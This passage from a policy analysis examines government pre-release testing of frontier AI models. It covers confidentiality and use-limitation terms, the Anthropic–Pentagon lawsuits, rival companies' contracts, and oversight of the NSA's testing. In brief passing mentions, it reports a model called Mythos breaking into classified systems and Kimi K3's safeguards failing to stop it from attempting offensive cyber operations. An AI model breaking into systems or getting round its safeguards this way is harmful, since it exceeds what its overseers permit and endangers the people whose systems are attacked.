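It also covers the other two duties, at least in part. Authorities may ask only for data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and using their powers under the act. They must protect the data with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. The American order has no equivalent deletion rule.

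Article 78 is still fairly permissive about sharing. It doesn't stop the Commission and the 27 member states from exchanging information and warnings, and they may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. A French developer's documents could therefore legally reach many officials in several countries. The deletion rule also leaves authorities some discretion, because they will usually be the first to judge whether they still need the data, and an investigation can last for years.

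Developers have a better chance of a remedy under EU law than under the American order, because they can sue the Commission for damages. In 1973 Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the Commission documents about the company's illegal pricing. The Commission passed on copies that helped Roche identify him, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. Adams sued, and in 1985 the European Court of Justice held the Commission responsible for half of his losses. A remedy that took 12 years would come far too late to help a developer whose model leaked.

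Article 92 lets the Commission request access to a model through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and requires it to adopt implementing rules on how it conducts evaluations and chooses experts. Much will depend on the detail of those rules. Good rules would favour the interface wherever it is enough, and would set a date for deleting files instead of leaving the timing to whoever holds them.

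### Showing source code to governments

Software companies have dealt with a similar problem for more than two decades. Under Microsoft's Government Security Program, approved governments could read Windows source code online with smart cards or visit the company's headquarters. Microsoft later let officials inspect code at its own "transparency centres" in several regions, including one in Beijing. Governments mainly wanted to check for hidden back doors.

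The programme has apparently done well at keeping code from outsiders, and no leak has been publicly traced to a participating government. Part of the source code for Windows 2000 and Windows NT appeared online in 2004, but the evidence pointed to a commercial partner that had licensed it. Code for Windows XP leaked in 2020, and nobody has publicly established where it came from.

It is much harder to judge whether governments kept what they learned away from their spies. China's participant was a state testing centre that security researchers later linked to the Ministry of State Security. According to a 2009 American diplomatic cable released through WikiLeaks, the arrangement had given a Chinese security company, Topsec, access to the code, and Topsec had employed a well-known hacker. The cable didn't show that anyone had used the code for an attack. But Microsoft could only partly control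 who read its code, and it couldn't control what those people did with their knowledge.

The Russian review of Hewlett Packard Enterprise's ArcSight software raised the same worry. ArcSight alerts companies and armed forces to intruders, so someone who knew its weaknesses might be able to hide from it. Hewlett Packard Enterprise said the code never left its premises, so there was nothing to return. The reviewer, the Russian contractor Echelon, told Reuters that it had to report any flaws to the Russian government, but did so only after telling the software's maker and getting its permission. That is a decent rule if a reviewer follows it. Reuters found no evidence that the review had led to a hack.

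Micro Focus, which had bought ArcSight by the time the story came out, nonetheless announced that it would restrict reviews by high-risk governments. The Pentagon had been using ArcSight without knowing about the review. In 2018 Congress required companies that sell software to the Pentagon to disclose whether they had let certain foreign governments inspect the code. An AI developer that gives a model to one government may likewise owe its other government customers a warning.

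### Managed access at chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also has to reconcile inspection with commercial secrecy. Inspectors need to confirm that a factory isn't making nerve gas, but its owner doesn't want them to learn how it makes a profitable pesticide. Under the treaty's "managed access" rules, the inspected country can limit what inspectors see as long as it makes every reasonable effort to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

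A country that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at short notice. During the inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may restrict chemical analysis to testing for particular banned substances, so that inspectors don't learn what else is in the sample. It may also limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random.

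An AI developer could do much the same. It might let testers see whether a classifier blocks each attack without showing them its code, or let them pick 50 safeguard documents at random from a list of 500. If the testers found a suspicious gap, the developer would have to resolve it another way.

No country has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows whether managed access would work against a host that was hiding something. But inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to industrial sites, and chemical companies have kept letting them in. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, has had more trouble protecting its own information. In 2018 the Dutch government expelled four Russian intelligence officers who had tried to hack the OPCW's network from a car parked nearby. In 2020 the OPCW found that two former inspectors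 had broken their confidentiality obligations over an investigation in Syria.

The treaty is weak on compensation. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, but the organisation itself isn't liable if one of them breaks the agreement. The 1998 US law that put the treaty into effect partly made up for this. It set a maximum of five years in prison for officials who wilfully disclose a company's confidential information, and it let companies sue the US government over certain losses from inspections. AI developers currently have only the Trade Secrets Act, which carries a maximum sentence of one year, and an order that gives them no right to sue. Congress could extend similar protection to them without otherwise changing the testing.

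### Replacing promises with technology

A developer can rely less on promises if the tester never receives the secret. The simplest way to ensure this is to run the tests on the developer's own machines, so the tester has no copy of the weights to leak, pass to another agency or delete.

The tester gives up privacy in return, because every question passes through the developer's computers. This is a serious problem when the questions are classified. If the NSA asks a model to attack a particular Iranian control system, the developer's staff could learn that the agency is interested in that system and perhaps that it knows of a weakness. A developer could also train its next model to do badly on the tester's questions. And the tester has to trust that the model behind the interface is the one the developer plans to release.

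It could also help if the developer promised not to record or read the tester's questions, but without records the developer would find it harder to detect a stolen login. The tester could also mix real questions with decoys. If a tester hides 100 real questions among 900 decoys, a developer that can't tell them apart has a one in ten chance of picking a real one, and the tester pays for ten times as many queries. Decoys hide what the tester is interested in, but not a secret that appears in the question itself.

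A tester can sometimes turn its secrets into something it is allowed to share. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge in a classified environment. It then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company's staff were allowed to see, but not the classified knowledge behind it. Anthropic used the list to write artificial conversations and train a classifier, which sorted about 96% of the conversations correctly in early tests. But such a list is less precise than the original secrets, and the agency may have to leave out the most important ones.

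Secure enclaves try to protect both sides at once. An enclave is a sealed area of a computer chip that keeps its contents encrypted even from the machine's owner. It works roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and the tester encrypts its questions.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, which both sides compare with the version they agreed on.
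3. If it matches, each side sends the chip its key.
4. The model answers the questions inside the enclave, and only the agreed results, such as a score for each topic, come out.
5. The chip erases its working memory when the test ends.

In principle, this meets all three duties for the weights and also hides the questions from the developer. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried the approach with Anthropic and UK AISI, using a small public model in place of a secret one. But a tester that sees only scores can't follow up on strange answers, and much of the best safety testing consists of doing so. Hacking tests, in which a model uses many tools over several hours, are also harder to run in a sealed environment than a fixed list of questions.

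Enclaves are also weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, a physical attack that extracted secret keys from leading enclave designs with less than $1,000 of equipment. An intelligence agency or a developer could easily afford that. The hardware would be safer if a third party that both sides trust held it and both sides supervised.

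Time-limited credentials are cheaper and ready to use now. The developer gives each tester a personal login that works for, say, 30 days and only from approved machines. Once it expires, a stolen login is useless, and an unapproved agency can't quietly keep using the model. However, testers may need to check after launch whether the developer has fixed a flaw, and would have to ask for access again. If a team ran 5,000 conversations with the model, it would also still have the transcripts it saved after its login expired, including any working attack code the model wrote.

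## Use-limitation terms that have been tried

Use-limitation terms restrict the purposes for which a government may use a model or what it learns from it. Developers rely on them because ending an agency's access doesn't control how it uses what it already has, such as working attack code that a model wrote during a test. These terms are even harder to enforce than confidentiality terms, because a stolen model may turn up on the internet, but an agency can misuse one for years without anyone outside noticing.

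### Four kinds of limit

The narrowest use-limitation terms allow only testing. The agency usually decides what counts as a test, and it has wide discretion because a realistic test closely resembles an attack. If the model runs on the developer's machines, the developer may notice a breach in the requests it receives, but if it runs on the agency's machines, only people inside the government can notice.

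A defence-only term, like the one that seems to govern Project Glasswing, allows real work that protects someone. But once the model finds a flaw, the agency can choose to repair it or exploit it, and in practice the agency's own staff decide whether they are complying. An outsider could check by comparing the flaws recorded in the logs with those reported to software makers. If the logs listed 200 serious flaws and the makers had heard about only 120, somebody should ask about the other 80. The makers can't make this comparison themselves because they don't see the logs.

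Another approach is to allow everything except a list of named uses. The supplier writes the list, but the customer first decides what it covers, and the wording is open to dispute. For example, a contract that forbids "mass" surveillance may not make clear whether the customer can search the messages of 5,000 people. Unless the supplier can monitor how the customer uses the model, it will probably learn of a breach only from a leak, a whistleblower or a court case.

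A contract term allowing "any lawful use" adds no limit beyond the law. Government lawyers decide what is lawful, often in secret, and a judge reviews their decision only if someone with the right to sue finds out about it. The uses the term allows can also change during the contract. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is a directive that the department can rewrite, so a use that violates the policy when the contract is signed could comply with it a few months later.

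### Anthropic's two prohibitions

The most detailed public account of a dispute over use-limitation terms is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The dispute concerned models the military was already using rather than early access, but it shows what can happen to a developer that insists on limiting use.

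American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. By January 2026 the terms were fairly permissive, allowing offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill people without human control. The Pentagon had seemed content with these limits. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

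That autumn, while discussing a new military platform for Claude, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. American agencies, for example, have bought phone location records from data brokers without a warrant, and a model might be able to follow millions of people through such records, which a few analysts could not do.

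On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might make it supply Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the Act would be used to secure a model the military needs, while the label would mean that the same model is too risky to use.

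Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The formal letter reached the company on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the official whose memorandum justified the designation, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract.

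Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials could call the company for an exception to one of its prohibitions. That raised a practical worry for the Pentagon, because an officer in the middle of an operation can't reasonably wait for a supplier to answer the phone. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that media reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, and to concerns that Anthropic had raised with the software company Palantir. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic didn't object to that use, and Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it.

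### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

In California, Lin suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's directive and the designation on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The law in her case, from 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. She read it as covering covert acts, not an open argument over a contract. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could shut Claude down during an operation, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them in public. But she said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

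In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

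The 2018 law is broader. The majority read it to cover the risk that any person may manipulate a product to deny its function. As Bot Mutiny quotes the ruling, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had pointed out that it had no way to switch off a model already on military systems. The majority replied that the Pentagon would need new versions, and that the company shapes each one through training. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deceptive acts, not a contractor's honest enforcement of limits the government dislikes. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority took key meanings from a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed elsewhere.

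The two courts could both be right about the laws, since the definitions differ, and the Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the law in her case. They disagree more directly about motive. The Washington majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Claude because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions. Lin had stronger evidence of punishment because her case also covered the president's ban and the order against all business with Anthropic. The government conceded that it had no legal basis for that order, and neither measure was necessary to keep Claude off military systems.

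The Pentagon can therefore still remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the NSA, part of the department that issued the designation, was using Mythos.

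The Washington ruling could affect early access too. If a developer trained a test copy to attack practice networks and refuse everything else, an official might use the majority's reading to argue that the developer had manipulated the model to deny its function. A court might well reject this, since a test copy isn't part of the military's working systems, and there is no public evidence that the Pentagon has tried the argument. Still, the ruling leaves other suppliers unsure what they may safely refuse, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns on behalf of the technology industry.

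### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the ban on Anthropic, and has published some of the wording. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", but under the contract the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit is weaker than Anthropic's prohibition because it disappears if the Pentagon changes its policy.

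After a public outcry, OpenAI took only days to add a clause under which, consistent with applicable law, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The clause also covers personal data bought from companies, and it comes close to one of the terms Anthropic wanted. However, the word "intentionally" could excuse an agency that collects Americans' messages while looking for foreigners'.

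OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, could not use its services under this contract without a further modification. But a developer can still give an excluded agency access through a separate arrangement, and the exclusion doesn't apply to early access under Executive Order 14409, which came three months later and gave the NSA a central role in the process.

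In addition to the contract wording, OpenAI said it would provide the models only through the cloud, run its own safeguards and keep cleared staff involved. This should give it a better chance of noticing a breach than Anthropic had. Amodei called these measures "safety theater" in an internal memo described by the federal court for the Northern District of California. He had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge, but outsiders can't test the safeguards.

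Google reportedly got less control. In April, The Information reported that Google's classified agreement allowed "any lawful government purpose". The agreement said the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gave Google no right to veto lawful operations, and required the company to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. The limits therefore express the parties' intentions more than restrictions Google can enforce.

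Axios reported in February that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems, but the contract doesn't appear to be public.

All three deals let the government decide what is lawful, and two also mention surveillance and weapons. This suggests the Pentagon could accept clauses on those subjects if they prohibited only what the law prohibits, or if the supplier had no power to enforce them. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law allowed more.

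### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

Trump turned the Pentagon's preferences into wider policy on 5 June, three days after his order on early access. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers how military and intelligence agencies obtain and use AI. It does not mention early access under that order, but several of its provisions would make any limit attached to that access harder to maintain.

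The memorandum tells agencies to give national security staff wide access to the leading frontier models "without delay". Under a testing-only term, a few staff would have to keep a model from colleagues whom the president wants to have it. That would make the term harder to keep, but the memorandum doesn't necessarily override it. Another passage describes the aim as closing the gap between what the public has and what national security staff have, which suggests fast adoption after release rather than use before it.

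The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially modify a system that American personnel depend on for their missions. This could conflict with a developer's best safeguard, which is to host the model itself and cut off a tester who breaks the rules. An expiry date agreed in advance should be acceptable, since the government will have approved it. A sudden cut-off would be harder to defend if staff had come to rely on the model, so an agency that let a test turn into regular use could argue that the developer must not interrupt it.

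Agencies must also end contracts and subcontracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), reads this requirement as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The published text is less explicit. A purely contractual limit, like Anthropic's, gives the supplier no power to disable anything, so the supplier could comply with the rule on vendor control and still forbid certain uses. But officials will apply the memorandum first, and it also calls for a classified annex that suppliers may not be able to read.

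Agencies can grant waivers for up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements". The government could therefore refuse to buy from a company because of its terms and still test its next model. This is sensible, because a dispute with the Pentagon doesn't make a developer's model less dangerous. A waiver could let the developer write a testing-only agreement, separate from any sale. It could also leave the developer dependent on officials' goodwill every year. Agency heads must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum does not require them to tell Congress or the public.

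The provision on sharing is the one most likely to defeat a limit by accident. By early October, the NSA and several departments were supposed to begin setting up "joint AI data and model exchanges" for work that national security agencies have in common. If the NSA put a test copy into such an exchange, an analyst at another agency might never learn that it came with conditions. A label on the file and a block on downloads could prevent this, but the memorandum doesn't mention either.

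The memorandum itself forbids unlawful surveillance and holds commanders and agency heads responsible for respecting civil liberties. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses these limits as lip service. That may be too harsh, since they bind officials, who can be disciplined for breaking them. But the limits mostly repeat the "any lawful use" standard, and the memorandum creates no rights that an outsider can enforce.

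### Following one breach

Suppose a developer gives the NSA an unreleased model for 30 days, for testing only, and puts the weights on a classified network. On day 12, a team uses the model to break into a foreign telephone company. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

The team and the staff who run the network are the most likely to notice. Their logs may show the model's instructions and the address it attacked. The agency's lawyers and inspector general could ask for those logs, but they would first need a reason to look. If the testers reported only a list of scores, their report would not reveal the operation.

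The developer would not see how the government used the model. According to the federal court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts to Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security customers. A monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the tool can't block anything. Once Claude is on the government's systems, the company can't access, change or shut it down.

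Even if a contractor does tell the developer, the developer's staff may now hesitate to ask the agency about it. Any supplier that suspected a breach would ask, but the Pentagon counted a similar question against Anthropic, even though it concerned a use that Anthropic didn't oppose.

The developer could demand the model back, but the agency might refuse or keep a copy. Withholding its next model is probably the developer's strongest response under a voluntary programme, but that would take effect months later, and the government might retaliate, as Lin found it did when it banned Anthropic's products in February. The developer could also go public, though staff with security clearances could be prosecuted for revealing a classified operation.

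The developer could complain to Congress, but an executive order signed on November 20 made this riskier. Crowell & Moring report that the order requires federal contractors to tell the White House immediately about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch. Contractors must also follow instructions to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. If the developer is a contractor, the White House could therefore learn about an inquiry before the committee gets an answer.

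The developer's remaining option is a lawsuit. Under Section 5(c) of Executive Order 14409, the order itself gives the developer no claim, so the developer would need a binding contract. Most large contract claims against the United States go to the Court of Federal Claims, which normally awards money rather than ordering an agency to stop what it is doing. If, hypothetically, a one-month licence would have cost $2 million, the court might treat that as the developer's loss, and the agency would pay years later what it would have paid for the licence at the start.

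The government could also argue that the case would expose state secrets. In a 2011 dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, secrecy prevented the courts from judging one of the contractors' main arguments, and the Supreme Court held that the courts should leave both sides where they stood. Under that approach, a developer suing over misuse would get no compensation and no order to stop it. A judge could examine some evidence in private, so the developer might still win, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

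The contract could make the breach easier to prove by requiring tamper-resistant logs, a copy of those logs for a cleared reviewer outside the testing team, and a network with no route to real targets. The isolated network would do most to prevent the operation, because a team would have to move the model off it before attacking anyone. The developer would still rely on the reviewer to report a breach.

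### Who should set the limits

The first argument for leaving limits to the government is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made this point in April when he wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The second argument is practical. If three suppliers each define "mass surveillance" differently, an officer using all three must learn three sets of rules, none of which Congress wrote.

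Dependence makes this worse. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, says the memorandum's central problem is that the United States relies on technology it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". A supplier that can change the rules after the military has built its systems around a model has considerable power over the military. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. Thayer, who also filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

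Suppliers can reply that they are only declining to sell a product for a purpose they think unsafe, which any seller may do. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Its objection to autonomous weapons was partly a warning about reliability, and the company that trained the model presumably knows some of its weaknesses better than the customer does.

"Lawful" is also a less reliable standard than it sounds. From 2006 the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, relying on a secret court's reading of a surveillance law. Edward Snowden made this public in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the law had never authorised it. Until that ruling, a supplier that had agreed to "any lawful use" would have had no good way to know whether its customer was complying.

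The fairest arrangement is probably for elected governments to decide what their agencies may do, and for suppliers to remain free to refuse to help. A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, and a supplier that dislikes the law can stay out of the market. Problems arise when the government punishes a refusal, or when a supplier accepts a contract and later tries to add conditions.

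Testing-only terms are easier to defend than Anthropic's prohibitions. The agency agrees to use its copy of the model only for testing and can negotiate separately for any other use, so the company isn't telling generals which operations are acceptable. Even someone who thinks companies should have no influence over military policy can agree that an agency should keep such a promise.

### What Congress might do

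No American statute appears to settle the question. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of the July hearing before Lin, reports that the next annual defence bill would forbid the Pentagon from designating a domestic company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. That would protect a developer's freedom to refuse, but the account seems to refer to the older law, under which Lin has already struck down the designation. If the bill doesn't change the 2018 law, the designation that survived in Washington could remain in force.

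Another proposal, a bill Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March, would directly restrict the Pentagon's use of AI for autonomous killing, domestic mass surveillance and launching nuclear weapons. If it passed, the term "any lawful use" would exclude much of what Anthropic refused to allow, and every supplier would face the same rule. Neither measure appeared to have become law by early December.

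Neither would do much to help a developer if an agency used its test copy in an operation. To protect the developer, Congress would have to forbid agencies from using a model supplied for testing for any other purpose without the developer's written consent, and let a judge with access to classified evidence order an agency to stop.

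## Who checks the government's testers

A law against misusing test copies would help developers only if someone outside the agency could find out when the agency broke it. It is currently unclear who that would be.

### The NSA writes the test and marks it

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps the Treasury and CISA write the classified benchmark and set the threshold, and the NSA director then decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that this leaves nobody outside with the technical expertise to catch errors. Senator Ted Budd reads the order as also letting the director decide who learns the results, although the relevant sentence could refer only to the decision to label a model.

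Many public bodies, including most driving-licence agencies, both write and mark their own tests, but learner drivers know the rules and can complain about an unfair examiner. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) compares the NSA's role with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where some mix of published criteria, public comment and records eventually lets courts and journalists review decisions. She accepts that there is a reason to classify the benchmark, since an adversary who saw it could work out which attacks the government can't detect.

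If the benchmark's threshold is too low, the government spends a month on a harmless model. If it is too high, a dangerous model goes straight to the public, and outsiders may not learn of the mistake until somebody uses the model in an attack.

The officials above the testers are not very independent of them either. Carter reported in October that the director of national intelligence would lead a new White House group on AI (*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its members include Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department helps write the benchmark.

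### What an auditor would have to establish

An auditor would first check whether the tests measure what they are supposed to. The auditor could run the benchmark on older models whose hacking ability is already well known and see whether it ranks them correctly. The auditor could also repeat some of the tests. Suppose the benchmark has 300 tasks and 10% of them are faulty, perhaps because a practice network was set up wrongly. If the auditor reran 30 tasks chosen at random, the chance of missing every faulty one would be about 4%.

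Checking that the testers keep secrets is mostly ordinary security work. The auditor would compare the people who opened the model with those authorized to do so, and look for copies that should have been deleted. The auditor could also plant a few false documents among the real ones, since finding one outside the agency would reveal a leak.

It is harder to check that the agency used the model only as agreed. The logs on the test machine might record an attack on a real network, but they wouldn't record an operation run from a second copy of the model. An auditor would therefore have to examine the agency's operations as well as its tests, and intelligence agencies are least willing to give that kind of access.

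An auditor needs much less access to check whether officials treat developers equally. Suppose two developers' models get almost the same score, but officials release one to 150 partners after five days and the other to 20 partners after 30 days. The auditor could spot this from a list of scores, dates and conditions, without access to the models, and could then ask the officials to explain the difference.

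Different people can do the four jobs. An accountant with a security clearance could check for equal treatment, but very few people could safely check operations.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

CAISI could have given outsiders something to compare with the NSA's judgments. On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. The Journal's unnamed sources identified Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials responsible, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI would apparently keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

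A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, telling the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The Commerce Department had also taken down its web page about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explaining why, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*.

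Senator Budd of North Carolina, a Republican, seems to have been the first senator to object publicly. On 26 June he wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement and wanted the agency to work with CAISI, but he asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that outside researchers build on CAISI's findings, and that its reports on security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid them.

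In an August letter, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked the commerce secretary to respond by 1 September with a justification for the halt. No reply to either letter appears to be public.

The halt was either short or partial. In July CAISI released a 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found that the Chinese open-weight model was about as capable at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. Six days later NIST published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covered a model from another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. The testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

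Since then CAISI has put out guidance and tools. In October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of the risks that models pose in chemistry. It was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments, until February 2027, on draft advice about measuring how much a model helps someone do a task. (The extra letters in both titles come from Trump's decision in September to rename AI "Super Intelligence", after which CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.)

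Published assessments of American models are the obvious gap. NIST's list of AI news shows none since June, although the list is incomplete and also leaves out the GLM-5.2 report. The gap began before the halt. In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor and UK AISI published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, but the model assessments CAISI published after that seem to have been mainly of Chinese models. CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so the public had seen only a small fraction of its work even before it was told to stop.

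The administration's AI Action Plan told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish the results as appropriate. Khanna's letter cites reports that CAISI's latest assessments no longer cover this. CAISI would also have found it hard to resist an instruction from the White House. Officials removed one head, Collin Burns, in April after four days, and the next, Chris Fall, left in July after three months.

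CAISI is now responsible for leading "unclassified evaluations", according to NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It can help other agencies develop their methods, but it has no stated role in checking the NSA's results.

### The American overseers

Several existing bodies could check the NSA's testing, and some have strong powers on paper. Hickok points out that the order gives none of them a specific role. It doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or provide for any outside audit.

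The NSA's inspector general is the closest check on the agency's testers. Its staff work inside the agency, hold the right clearances, and can demand documents and interview employees. In 2013 the office told Senator Chuck Grassley that it had confirmed 12 cases since 2003 in which employees had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance tools, some of them to spy on partners or love interests. Some of these cases came to light only because the employee confessed. An inspector general therefore protects reasonably well against a tester who breaks the rules, but less well against a use that the agency's leaders and lawyers have approved. The NSA's and the Pentagon's inspectors general also examined the NSA's adoption of AI in 2022, so both have some experience with the subject.

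Inspectors general are less independent of the people they investigate than their powers suggest. The defense secretary can stop an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, although Congress must then be told. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's Robert Storch, who had previously been the NSA's inspector general. In September a judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. After this, an inspector general may be cautious about investigating a programme that the president values.

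The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, so the president can't just replace its staff. It has auditors with security clearances and has studied AI for years, and in 2021 it published a framework for auditing government AI systems. It has a legal right to agencies' records and can sue to get them, unless the president has designated the activity as foreign intelligence. Most of its access to intelligence agencies depends on their cooperation. In 2008 its head told a Senate hearing that the GAO still had office space at the NSA but didn't use it, because Congress wasn't asking it to do any work there.

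The House and Senate intelligence committees can make such a request, and can also demand briefings, issue subpoenas and cut budgets. The law requires agencies to keep the committees fully informed, but members usually can't tell anyone what they learn. Senator Ron Wyden knew about the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records before the public did. At an open hearing in March 2013, he asked the director of national intelligence whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans, and the director falsely denied it. Wyden could not reveal the truth, and the public learned it from Edward Snowden three months later. The committees have already produced useful information on AI, such as Senator Warner's account of Mythos breaking into classified systems. But the committees have few technical staff and would struggle to rerun a benchmark.

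Courts can look at classified evidence, and their rulings bind the president. So far they have revealed more about the government's dealings with AI developers than any other overseer, mainly through Anthropic's lawsuits. But a judge has to wait for somebody to sue. The order gives developers no rights to enforce, and a person whose messages an agency has searched rarely knows. Hickok thinks freedom-of-information requests won't uncover the benchmark or its results. This is probably right about the benchmark, but Protect Democracy's lawsuit shows that requesters can at least make the government identify what it is withholding and defend its reasons.

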